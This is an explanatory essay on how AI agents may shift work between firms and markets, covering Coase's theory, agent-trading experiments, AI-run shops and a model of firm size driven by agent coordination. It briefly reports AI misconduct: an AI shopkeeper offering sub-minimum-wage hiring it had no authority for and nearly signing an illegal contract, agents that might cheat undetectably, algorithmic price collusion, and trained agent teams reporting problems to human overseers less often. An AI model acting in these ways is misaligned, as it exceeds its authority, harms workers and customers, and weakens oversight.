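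Five cases are far too few to establish a rule. Two of them, Simon's forecast and the one about markets, had no clear winner. In the other three, theory did better than the assumption of no change once and worse twice. If the two were equally good, theory would do that badly or worse half the time by chance. These forecasts are also famous, and people tend to remember bold ones. Less dramatic predictions, such as that companies would keep growing more complicated, may have been more accurate but attracted less attention. The scores also involve judgment. Leavitt and Whisler would have scored better if they had written about the 1990s, when companies removed layers of management.

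Some of the cases are also more informative than others. Simon's success is weak evidence for his theory, because the machines he described did not exist in 1985 and nobody could observe whether a company stays a hierarchy when machines can do every job in it. Keynes's failure is more informative because the wealth he predicted arrived but the short working week did not, so something was wrong with his account of how people would respond to being rich.

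Unlike most of the other forecasters, the engineers could see working examples of what they were predicting. By 1904 some factories already used unit drive, and their managers had reported what they gained from it. The engineers only had to judge whether other factories would copy them. Keynes could point to decades of falling working hours, but to no country where people worked 15 hours a week. One success is weak evidence for a method, but it suggests looking for unusual organisations that already exist and asking what stops others from imitating them.

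The assumption of no change also has an uneven record. A forecaster who started from the 1817 registers and assumed that the federal government would always employ the same share of the population would have predicted about 3,200 employees in 1859, a little over half the actual number. The same assumption made in 1859 would have predicted only a fifth of the actual number in 1905. The two periods are about equally long, and a forecaster who looked only at past staff numbers would have had little warning that the second error would be so much larger. Someone who had also seen travel times fall would have had reason to expect faster growth, but no way to calculate how much faster.

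## Will AI agents shift work from firms to markets?

Malone, Yates and Benjamin expected computer networks to move work from companies to markets, but large companies and outside contracting both grew. The theory behind their forecast can explain either result, depending on which costs fall. Economists now apply it to AI agents, which could find suppliers and bargain with them on a company's behalf.

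### Why firms exist, and why they stop growing

In the usual economic account, prices coordinate work. If one industry needs more engineers, it pays more and engineers move there. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that inside a company, a worker instead changes departments because a manager says so. He asked why anyone would need managers if prices coordinated work so well.

Coase's answer was that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to discover prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with a single employment contract, which is most useful when the employer can't yet tell what work it will need. Economists call the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them transaction costs, though Essential Scholars (2023) notes that Coase's term in 1937 was "marketing costs".

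Managing people also costs money, or one giant firm could produce everything. As a firm grows, its managers have more to oversee and make more mistakes about where to put people and machines. So a firm grows until managing the next job itself would cost as much as buying the work from outside.

Better communication can make firms larger or smaller. Coase expected the telephone and telegraph to enlarge firms, because managers could direct distant staff more cheaply. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, and that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced that cost more than it reduced the cost of managing.

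### What contracts leave out

Economists made little use of Coase's article until Oliver Williamson built a research programme on it decades later, as AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm* recounts. Williamson studied why some dealings are much riskier than others. The risk often comes from specialised investments combined with contracts that can't cover every possibility.

Suppose a supplier spends $1 million on moulds that fit only one carmaker's doors, and the carmaker later wants a change that the contract doesn't mention. The carmaker can press for a lower price because nobody else will buy the doors, or the supplier can demand a higher one because a rival would need a year to make new moulds. A supplier that foresees this dispute may not buy the moulds. If the carmaker makes its own doors, a manager can order the change.

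AI agents could draft a contract that covers a thousand cases instead of fifty, and renegotiate with little effort when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. But moulds made for one car would still fit only that car, so one side could still exploit the other's dependence on the deal. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) suggests that such opportunism may matter less once machines carry out most transactions. That seems doubtful as long as the machines act for owners with opposing interests, because a good negotiating agent would exploit the same advantage.

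*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an AI agent's instructions to an incomplete contract, because a designer can't specify in advance everything the agent should do. A company that replaces a supplier or an employee with an agent therefore still has to worry about what its instructions leave out.

### How agents could make dealing cheaper

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that transaction costs consist largely of human labour that agents could do for very little. Take a bakery that employs a driver and considers using couriers instead:

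1. **Search:** The baker might phone three couriers. An agent can ask every courier in the city for a quote and read all their reviews.
2. **Bargaining:** The agent can negotiate with all of them at once, for weeks if necessary, because its time costs only computing power.
3. **Contracting:** It can write terms for this bakery's routes and hours, which would not be worth a lawyer's fee.
4. **Enforcement:** It can check each delivery against the agreed time and claim a refund for every late one, even if the refund is only a dollar.

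If all four steps become cheap, the bakery has less reason to employ a driver. Shahidi and colleagues also expect the growth of markets that hardly exist today. Since 1962, economists have had a method for matching workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. But the method requires each side to rank its options, and few people could rank thousands of jobs. An agent might work out a person's ranking from a conversation with them.

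These savings depend on how accurately the agent represents its owner's preferences. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes economist Annie Liang's model, in which slightly inaccurate AI "clones" of people search for matches among an unlimited number of other clones. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. So agents will probably take over the buying of courier services well before the choice of a business partner.

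### The costs that agents add

Markets can become congested when transacting is easy. If an agent can write a tailored job application in seconds, employers receive far more applications and spend more on sorting them, a cost the applicants don't bear. One remedy is to charge for access. Shahidi and colleagues point out that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI systems for each visit.

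Sellers will also try to manipulate agents. They can write product descriptions that make a language model more likely to choose their products, or make prices so complicated that they are hard to compare even with software. A platform that supplies its customers' agents may steer them towards the sellers it favours. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, and it mostly didn't. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from laboratories and from German petrol stations that pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. Higher market prices give companies a reason to do more work themselves instead of buying it from others.

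AI agents also make it harder to know who one is dealing with. One person can run a thousand agents under different names, so an agent's good reputation means little unless someone has verified who is behind it. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect of these changes on welfare as an empirical question.

### One job, two prices

Suppose a company can do a job itself for 100, plus 20 for coordinating the work. A supplier would charge 95, but dealing with the supplier costs another 40.

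| | Do it inside | Buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 + 20 = 120 | 95 + 40 = 135 |
| Dealing costs fall by three quarters | 100 + 20 = 120 | 95 + 10 = 105 |
| Coordination costs fall by three quarters | 100 + 5 = 105 | 95 + 40 = 135 |
| Both fall by three quarters | 100 + 5 = 105 | 95 + 10 = 105 |

If agents cut only the cost of dealing, the company should buy, because buying costs 105 and doing the work in-house costs 120. If they cut coordination costs by the same fraction, both options cost 105. The outcome depends on how much each cost falls, so knowing that agents will make markets cheaper isn't enough to predict where the work will go. In this example, buying is cheaper only if dealing costs fall by more than 37.5 percent plus half the percentage fall in coordination costs. If coordination costs halve, dealing costs must fall by more than 62.5 percent.

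The starting levels of the two costs matter too. If both fall by the same fraction, doing the job inside the company stays cheaper until that fraction reaches three quarters, after which buying is cheaper. This is because the job itself, before other costs, costs 95 at the supplier and 100 inside the company. Malone, Yates and Benjamin made a similar argument about computer networks. The argument fails if the company is as good at the job as its suppliers, or if agents bring new costs. In the table's second row, an extra 15 per purchase for screening out fake suppliers would cancel the advantage of buying.

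A real company has thousands of jobs, and the costs of doing the work in-house and of buying it from a supplier differ from job to job. Making it cheaper to deal with suppliers will move only the jobs for which those two costs were already close. Forecasting the effect on an industry therefore requires knowing how many such jobs there are. Company accounts don't help much, because they show what a firm paid its suppliers but not what it would have spent doing the same work itself.

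### What economists leave open

Hadfield and Koh ask what would limit the size of a firm that consisted mostly of AI agents. The familiar limits seem to come from human traits: people share what they know slowly and incompletely, and most need supervision because they would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a company can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. Their work also produces data for training better agents, which would give the largest firms a growing advantage.

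Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model that Koh helped to develop. In it, falling organisational costs eventually cause an economy of many specialised firms to change suddenly into one of a few large firms that each operate in many industries. This is the opposite of a shift to markets, and a forecaster who extrapolated from past firm sizes would get little warning of it.

The same chapter gives reasons why large numbers of agents might be hard to manage. Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors don't average out, and some might cheat in ways that people can't detect. Hadfield and Koh do not say which effect will be stronger, but researchers, including Imas, Koh and Legg, are now trying to use formal models to derive the size of firms from assumptions about agents.

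Chatterji and colleagues expect that economists will have to revise most of their theories of the firm. One of these, by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, holds that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. If AI infrastructure becomes the most valuable asset, the boundaries of firms may depend largely on who owns it. Companies also keep some work in-house to protect their know-how. If AI systems can work out a competitor's know-how anyway, companies will no longer have that reason to avoid outside suppliers.

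It is also somewhat unclear what would count as a shift to markets. Coase distinguished firms from markets by their use of direction instead of prices, but he observed that a department store could let its sections bid for floor space. A company might likewise own 10,000 agents and have them bid against each other for tasks. It would legally be a single firm, but its work would be organised largely as a market, and statistics on the number and size of companies would not show this.

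### What the law would have to supply

When an agent breaks a contract, the other side needs someone to sue. People and companies have registered identities, but Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have nothing equivalent. One solution they discuss is for a government to require a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee, and an owner who tells an agent to make a million dollars can foresee little of what it will do.

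Alternatively, the law could treat agents as persons, as it does corporations, so that they could sue and be sued. Each agent would then need assets that a court could seize, or a judgment against it would be worthless. Agent markets would also need records of past conduct that agents can't falsify, though a permanent blacklist could exclude a useful agent over one accident. Agents that work in law or finance might also need licences.

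Some of this already exists. In 2024 the European Union extended liability for defective products to software. Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* describes a Google DeepMind paper by Nenad Tomasev and others that proposes digital credentials, reputation systems and audit trails. The paper also proposes confining agents to a "sandbox economy" with controlled links to the human economy.

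The lack of legal rules on who is responsible for AI agents probably favours firms, because a company is already a legal person with assets and can be held responsible for the agents it uses internally. Coase made a similar point about sales taxes, which encourage larger firms because they fall on purchases but not on the same work done inside a firm. Whether legislatures will pass such rules is a question for theories of the state.

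### Experiments in which agents trade

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up in December 2025, in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had a budget of $100 and bargained for a week without consulting its owner. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The owners generally thought the deals were fair, but one agent bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had.

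Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with real exchanges in only one. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. People with the weaker model didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model. If large companies can afford better agents than their suppliers, the suppliers may lose money in the same way without knowing it.

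The experiment is good evidence that agents can search and bargain with little effort, but it hardly tested whether deals could be enforced. The traders were colleagues and their employer had promised that the exchanges would take place, so in a sense the market worked so well because it was inside a firm.

Simulated markets have worked less well. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents on both sides searched, negotiated and paid, and small changes in the rules meaningfully changed the results. Customers lost out because their agents made mistakes, even though the agents had no interests of their own. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyer and seller agents haggled over real consumer products, and, according to Hadfield and Koh, some models got much better deals than others.

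*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared AI agents with people from earlier experiments in markets where the seller knows more than the buyer, as a mechanic does about a car. Some AI buyers kept going back to sellers when they would have earned more on average by staying out of the market. This is a problem for applying Coase's theory to AI agents. In that theory, firms stay efficient because people can buy elsewhere if a manager does the job badly. If agents ignore better alternatives, work may not go to whoever can do it at the lowest cost.

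### Experiments in which agents run a business

Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs also had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It did badly at first. The Decoder reports that it turned down $100 for a product worth $15. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which the shop rarely had a week with a loss.

When Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI "CEO", discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the CEO approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had the same weaknesses, much as Hadfield and Koh feared. Making the shopkeeper research costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding the CEO. Coordinating agents inside a firm therefore takes resources, and may require some of the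 bureaucracy that human firms have.

The shop also came close to legal trouble. Its agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, which a 1958 American law forbids. The AI shopkeeper also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the stock, although this was below California's minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone. Staff stepped in both times, but either mistake could have led to a lawsuit if the agents had been dealing with strangers.

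Andon Labs then opened businesses that serve the public. In each, a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics, while people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs is the legal employer of the workers at the San Francisco shop. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that this shop began with a budget of $100,000 and rent of $7,500 a month, and lost about $13,000 early on. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop's AI manager later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written.

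An AI-managed café in Stockholm has done worse. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the AI had spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. It obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent and run their own online businesses. Eight of the businesses listed in December 2026 had made 11 sales in total, and all eight were losing money.

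These results are weak evidence about whole industries. Many new cafés lose money, and Andon Labs had no human-run café on the same street for comparison. Average performance may also be the wrong measure, because the owner of one successful agent-run shop could copy its software to thousands of others. The shops also don't show whether agents will shift work towards firms or markets, because Andon Labs decided in advance that each shop would be a firm with a boss.

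*Diagon* (2026) comes closer to Coase's comparison. In one version of its experiment, AI agents trade tasks in a labour market, and in another, each agent completes its own tasks with the same tools. But an agent that does all its own work is more like a self-employed person than a firm. A fuller test would add a version in which one agent assigns tasks to the others, and would count the costs of both assigning and trading tasks.

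## How can the size and make-up of firms be an outcome of the model?

Forecasting the size of firms with Coase's theory requires knowing what it will cost to coordinate AI agents inside a company. The example of one job with two prices assumed that cost. In *Organizing Intelligence*, the economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg instead work out how large firms will be, and whom they will employ, from what people and AI agents can do.

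Every worker in their model, human or AI, has a score for each productive skill and a separate score for coordination. The skills determine competence, which is how well a worker does tasks. Coordination is how well a worker cooperates with others as the group grows. Coordination is poor if workers lose information when they hand over a job, or pursue their own goals instead of the firm's. Workers take the best-paid job they can find, firms can hire any mix of people and AI, and a new firm enters whenever it could make a profit. The number of firms and their size, staff and wages all result from these choices.

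People and AI also differ in supply. There are only so many skilled people, so firms bid up their pay when demand grows. A firm that wants more AI can run another copy, and every copy costs the same amount in rented computing power. AI therefore never becomes scarce in the model, however useful it is.

### How output depends on the size of a firm

In the paper's worked example, output per worker is

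$$\frac{F}{m}=L\times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)}\times(1+m)^{c}\times\frac{1}{1+m}$$

where $F$ is the firm's output, $m$ its number of workers, $L$ its competence and $c$ the average coordination of its workers. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises from 2.4 for one worker to 4.5 for six, but can never exceed 5.8. The last two terms work against each other: each worker builds on what colleagues have done, but also has to spread attention over more of them. If $c$ is below 1, the loss of attention outweighs the benefit from colleagues, and in a large enough firm it outweighs the gain from dividing up the work too.

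Output per worker is highest where one more worker would add as much through the division of work as it costs in coordination:

$$\frac{1.75}{(1+m)^2}=\frac{1-c}{1+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m^*=\frac{1.75}{1-c}-1.$$

At a coordination of 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Competence doesn't appear in this formula because it multiplies output by the same factor at every size. Better skills therefore make a firm more productive but don't change its best size.

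Imas, Koh and Legg concede that this equation is somewhat ad hoc. They prove their general results under looser conditions, but the example shows the mechanism well.

### Six coders, six writers and two coordinators

| | Coding | Writing | Coordination | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Coordinator | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 2 |

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill and its average writing skill, so it is low if either skill is weak. A coder working alone, with a coding skill of 9 and a writing skill of 1, has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, compared with an ordinary average of 5.

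Six coders produce 3.6 units each if they work alone and 5.0 each in one firm. Twelve coders would produce 59.5 units in two firms of six but only 57.2 in a single firm of twelve, so they would form two firms.

A writer alone also scores 1.8, so testing individuals would give no reason to expect a mixed team to do better. But a team of three coders and three writers has average skills of 5 and 5, which gives it a competence of 5. The product sells for 0.3, and one AI copy costs 1 to run. Output per person rises from 5.0 to 13.8, and a coder's pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although no coder has got better at coding. Imas, Koh and Legg call this effect "mosaic intelligence". Copies of a single AI model can't produce it among themselves, because they all have the same strengths and gaps.

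The coordinators score lowest on any test of coding or writing. Adding one to a team of six lowers its average competence from 5 to 4.4, but raises its average coordination to 0.78 and its best size to seven. The firm's output rises by 8.3 units, from 82.7 to 91.0. A seventh member equally weak at both tasks, but with an ordinary coordination of 0.75, would have added only 2.6 units, so more than two thirds of the coordinator's contribution comes from making the others more productive. She earns 2.41, compared with the 0.70 she could make alone.

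### Four kinds of AI

The firms can sell in two markets. One is "deep", meaning so large that a few firms' output doesn't affect the price. The other is a niche market, where the price falls to zero if firms try to sell 200 units. People who don't work in these firms get 0.25 elsewhere, which economists call their outside option. Imas, Koh and Legg then introduce AI with four combinations of abilities.

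| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| AI copies per firm, deep market | – | About 7 | About 7 | One giant firm | One giant firm |
| Coder's or writer's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
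| Coordinators in work | 2 | 2 | 2 | About 1 | 0 |

All twelve coders and writers keep a job in every column.

In the example, minimal AGI scored alone matches the average person. Each copy produces only 4.9 units, far less than a person in a mixed team, so nobody loses their job to it. But firms keep adding copies until the price in the deep market falls from 0.30 to 0.20, an AI firm's cost of producing one unit. This lower price reduces people's pay.

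Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks and no better at working together, so AI firms still have about seven copies. Coordinators now earn more than coders and writers. A firm of AI copies that has reached its best size will pay a person up to

$$r\left(\frac{\text{person's skill}}{\text{AI's skill}}+(c_{\text{person}}-c_{\text{AI}})\ln(1+m)\right)$$

where $r$ is the rent for one AI copy and the person's skill is an average over the tasks. For the coordinator this is 1/12 + 0.19 × ln 8, or 0.48. Her own coding and writing are worth a twelfth of an AI copy, and the other 0.39 is what she adds to the work of the copies around her.

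Supercooperative AI is mediocre at the tasks, but its copies work together so well that one giant firm supplies the deep market. Coordination is no longer scarce, and about one of the two coordinators loses her job. With superintelligence, AI is better than people at everything, and both coordinators lose their jobs. Coders and writers can still compete in the niche market by accepting much less pay than it costs to rent an AI copy. Imas, Koh and Legg add that this case describes AI only just past the threshold of superintelligence, and they don't consider what happens to jobs if it improves further.

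The wages are easy to misread because wages and prices are measured in multiples of the rent of an AI copy. A coder's pay is about 90% lower in the column for supercompetent AI than in the column for no AI, but the price of the product is lower by the same proportion, so her pay buys nearly 14 units of it in both cases. Whether she is poorer depends on the prices of food and housing, which are not in the model.

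### When one firm can serve the whole market

As coordination approaches 1, the best size of a firm grows quickly, to 34 workers at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. At a coordination of 1.05, a very large firm can double its output with 1.94 times as many AI copies, and at 1.60 it needs only 1.54 times as many. One firm can then supply everybody more cheaply than two firms that each supply half.

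Imas, Koh and Legg prove that below the threshold, a growing market attracts more firms of limited size, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero. Above it, firms about as large as the market end up producing almost all output. Firms may shrink again later, because AI that coordinates even better needs fewer copies to produce everything customers will buy.

Costs change much less at the threshold than the number of firms does. In the example's formula, a firm of 10,000 copies with a coordination of 1.01 produces about 17 percent more per copy than a firm of the best size at 0.99, which is 174 copies. An economist who missed the threshold could therefore forecast prices fairly well but be wrong about who produces the goods. The jump is sudden only in an infinitely large market. In a market of ordinary size, production would become concentrated over a range of coordination values around 1.

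Firm size is therefore much harder to forecast near the threshold. If a forecaster can measure coordination to within 0.02, a measurement of 0.78 puts the best size between 6 and 8 workers, but a measurement of 0.97 puts it anywhere between 34 and 174.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

To study how people lose their jobs, Imas, Koh and Legg raise the outside option from 0.25 to 1, which is also the rent of an AI copy. They then improve AI in two ways.

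In one case, people and AI work side by side in the same firm. As the AI's skill at each task rises from 3 to 3.15, the firm cuts its coders and writers from 4.6 to 2.4 (the model allows fractions of a worker). At about 3.3 it employs none, but anyone watching the firm would see this coming from the earlier cuts.

In the other case, people work in human-only firms that compete with AI-only firms. AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve coders and writers have work until coordination reaches about 0.852, when AI firms become cheaper, every human firm closes and all twelve lose their jobs. An improvement from 0.85 to 0.86 raises output per AI copy by only about 2.5 percent, which would be easy to overlook. The AI firms that replace the human firms have about 11 copies each, so sudden job losses don't require a giant firm or a coordination above 1.

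Whether people and AI work in the same firms or separate ones depends on how their abilities combine. Mixed firms do well when people and AI are good at different tasks. Separate firms do better when people and AI have similar skills but one side coordinates better, because adding the poorer coordinators would hold the firm back. An economy can move from one pattern to the other as AI improves. Unemployment might then rise slowly before it jumps, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the slow phase would miss the jump.

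The jump also depends on the outside option. If people could get only 0.25 elsewhere, the same coders and writers would accept a small pay cut at a coordination of 0.86 and keep working. Unemployment benefits and minimum wages help to determine the lowest pay people take, so whether pay falls or mass unemployment follows depends on institutions that the model holds fixed. Korinek and colleagues found a similar result when they varied how quickly wages adjust.

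### Two effects on wages

Imas, Koh and Legg split the effect of better AI on a person's wage into two parts. The technology effect is the change in what an employer would pay if it kept the same staff and the same number of AI copies. The reorganisation effect is the change that comes from the employer's response, which may be to grow or shrink, use a larger share of AI, or hire people with different skills.

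Better AI coordination can raise or lower a human coordinator's pay. As AI improves, her lead over it shrinks, which tends to lower her pay. But firms also grow, and good coordination is worth more in a large firm. In the pay formula above, a lead of 0.1 is worth 0.21 times an AI copy's rent in a firm of 7 and 0.46 times that rent in a firm of 100. In one numerical example from the paper, the coordinators' wage first rises because firms are growing, then falls as AI improves further. If firms had stayed as they were, the wage would have fallen from the start.

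Reorganisation also affects wages by removing employers. A few small human-only firms can keep everyone's pay above the outside option, because other firms have to match what they offer. If AI firms drive these small firms out of business, pay can fall a long way even though very little of the industry's output has moved to other firms.

Task-based models like those of Acemoglu and of Korinek and colleagues leave all of this out. Imas, Koh and Legg show that such a model is a special case of theirs, in which a firm's size has no effect on output per worker, so it makes no difference where one firm ends and another begins. In another of their examples, AI is twice as productive as people at each of 100 tasks, and people won't work for less than 0.6 of the rent of an AI copy. A task-based model would predict that nobody has a job, because a person does half as much as a copy and so is worth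 at most half its rent. With firms in the model, people keep jobs as coordinators until AI's coordination reaches about 0.88, compared with 0.95 for people.

### Other ways to derive the size of a firm

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano models a firm whose size is limited by its experts' time. Workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rare ones up to a manager who knows more. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and can't solve a fifth of them, and the manager needs half an hour for each problem passed up. Each worker then takes up a tenth of the manager's time, so the manager can support ten workers.

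If AI tools let the workers solve nine out of ten problems, the manager can support twenty people. Better communication has the same effect if it halves the time each question takes. More competent staff therefore make the team larger in Garicano's model, but competence doesn't change the best size in *Organizing Intelligence*. Garicano's limits are also easier to observe, because a researcher can count how often staff ask for help and measure how long the answers take. Imas, Koh and Legg give each worker a coordination score and don't specify who reports to whom.

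Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs put AI into such a hierarchy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). AI with little knowledge takes over routine work and moves people into specialised problem-solving, which makes firms smaller. AI with a lot of knowledge answers the hard questions and moves people back to routine work, which makes firms larger. The most knowledgeable people gain most if AI can work on its own, and the least knowledgeable gain most if it can only assist. The rent for AI in their model depends on what it could produce alone, so AI becomes more expensive as it improves. In *Organizing Intelligence* the rent never changes, which is one reason human wages fall so far.

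*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a third model, in which a team has a fixed amount of work and each extra member leaves less for the others but adds to the coordination needed. As AI agents become ten times as capable, the best size of a human team falls from 100 to 18. The model assumes that faster agents triple the coordination needed per person. Without that assumption, the best size would fall only to 32.

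When AI gets better at tasks, the best size of a firm stays the same, rises or falls, depending on the model. The results differ because each model includes a different limit: attention, experts' time, or the amount of work to do. All three limits probably apply somewhere. The amount of work limits an insurance office with a fixed number of claims but not a software company with more orders than it can handle, so a forecaster would have to find out which limit matters most in each industry.

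### How well AI agents work together now

The model depends on how much more AI agents achieve as their number grows, which researchers have only begun to measure. Imas, Koh and Legg rely mainly on an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents achieve about what a single agent would achieve with three to five times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens as one agent for the same result, but could in theory finish in half the time.

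In the model's terms, Ord's estimate puts AI's coordination between 0.48 and 0.68, well below the threshold of 1. With the other numbers from the worked example, the best firm would have only two to four copies. This translation is very rough because Ord compared tokens with test results and didn't measure a business's output. It also leaves out the value of finishing sooner, as Imas, Koh and Legg point out. In a forum comment, Ord suspects that teams may become more competitive on very long jobs, where a single agent's earlier reasoning no longer fits into its memory and it has to work from summaries.

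Whether adding agents helps depends on the task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, compared 180 arrangements of agents. Teams did much better on work that splits into parallel parts and worse on work where each step depends on the one before. According to figures Imas, Koh and Legg quote from this research, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says steps that must happen in sequence limit the gain from extra helpers, much as approvals limited the gain from AI drafting in the claims office. The teams broadly followed this pattern, though the results varied by model.

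Agents also have trouble pooling what they know. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked four agents to agree on a decision. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85 percent of runs, and Azhar and Warren say nobody knows why. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that copies of an AI model can combine their knowledge without loss. They also suggest that coordination can differ widely between models released at about the same time.

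Experiments with different team sizes find something like a best size. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 agents into teams, and teams of intermediate size beat both 100 separate agents and one team of 100. In *AgentFugue* (2026), where copies of one model shared their findings on a web-research test, the average quality of the agents' work stopped improving at about five agents, but the team's combined answer kept improving up to eight, the largest number tested. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that adding planning agents still helped at sixteen, but adding agents to write or check code made no difference after four.

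Training can improve coordination. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive who could hire up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same reward, based on the company's result. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the company of nine scored 39.0 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for the same model alone. The company did better on 12 of 16 tests, though not on the coding tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Two models without this training mostly did worse in a company than alone.

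The agents also changed how they organised themselves. The share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent in software projects, and agents reviewed each other's work more often. But when Zarov and colleagues let a single agent reason for longer, using as many tokens as the whole company, it achieved about four fifths of the company's gain. The company's clearest advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

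In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches management, goes further. He had expected that people would need to design organisations of agents carefully, as they do companies, but now thinks organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, supports the view that very large groups are practical, since Zarov and colleagues report that the group that made the final proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. But Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and most of the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time.

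Present AI is therefore probably well below the threshold, but a forecast that keeps it there for ten years would assume that training stops helping. To estimate when AI might cross the threshold, a forecaster would need a series of comparable measurements across several generations of models, which nobody has yet published. Imas, Koh and Legg propose a test that involves running more and more copies of a model, with the same computing power per copy, and recording how fast total output grows.

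### What the model still takes as given

Imas, Koh and Legg say repeatedly that their scenarios are not forecasts. They chose the numbers to illustrate a mechanism, and for some curves they checked only a sample of points to see whether a rival firm could enter at a profit. Their model does show that the size and staff of firms can be calculated as outcomes, which *GATE* and the task-based models don't do. The calculation depends on several fixed assumptions.

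One simplification is that the model treats coordination as a single number. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) separates three influences on whether a team beats a single agent: how much one agent improves with more computing power, how much information a short message preserves, and how often agents fail at the same time. An engineer could improve the messages without making the agents less likely to fail together. Working well with other agents can also differ from working well with people. As Zarov and colleagues trained their companies of agents, the agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, which a human owner might not consider better coordination.

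Another assumption is that the rent for AI stays at 1 however many copies firms run. A boom in AI firms would increase demand for chips and electricity, which could push the rent up, while better chips could bring it down. The outcome is quite sensitive to the rent. In the example of sudden job losses, with AI's coordination still at 0.80, a 13 percent fall in the rent would put all the coders and writers out of work. A forecaster who measured AI's abilities perfectly could still get the timing of job losses wrong by misjudging the rent.

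The model also holds competition and property fixed. Anyone can rent the same AI at the same price, and even a giant firm that supplies the whole market makes no profit, because a rival could replace it at once. The model leaves out regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts, all of which the paper mentions as real obstacles to such a firm.

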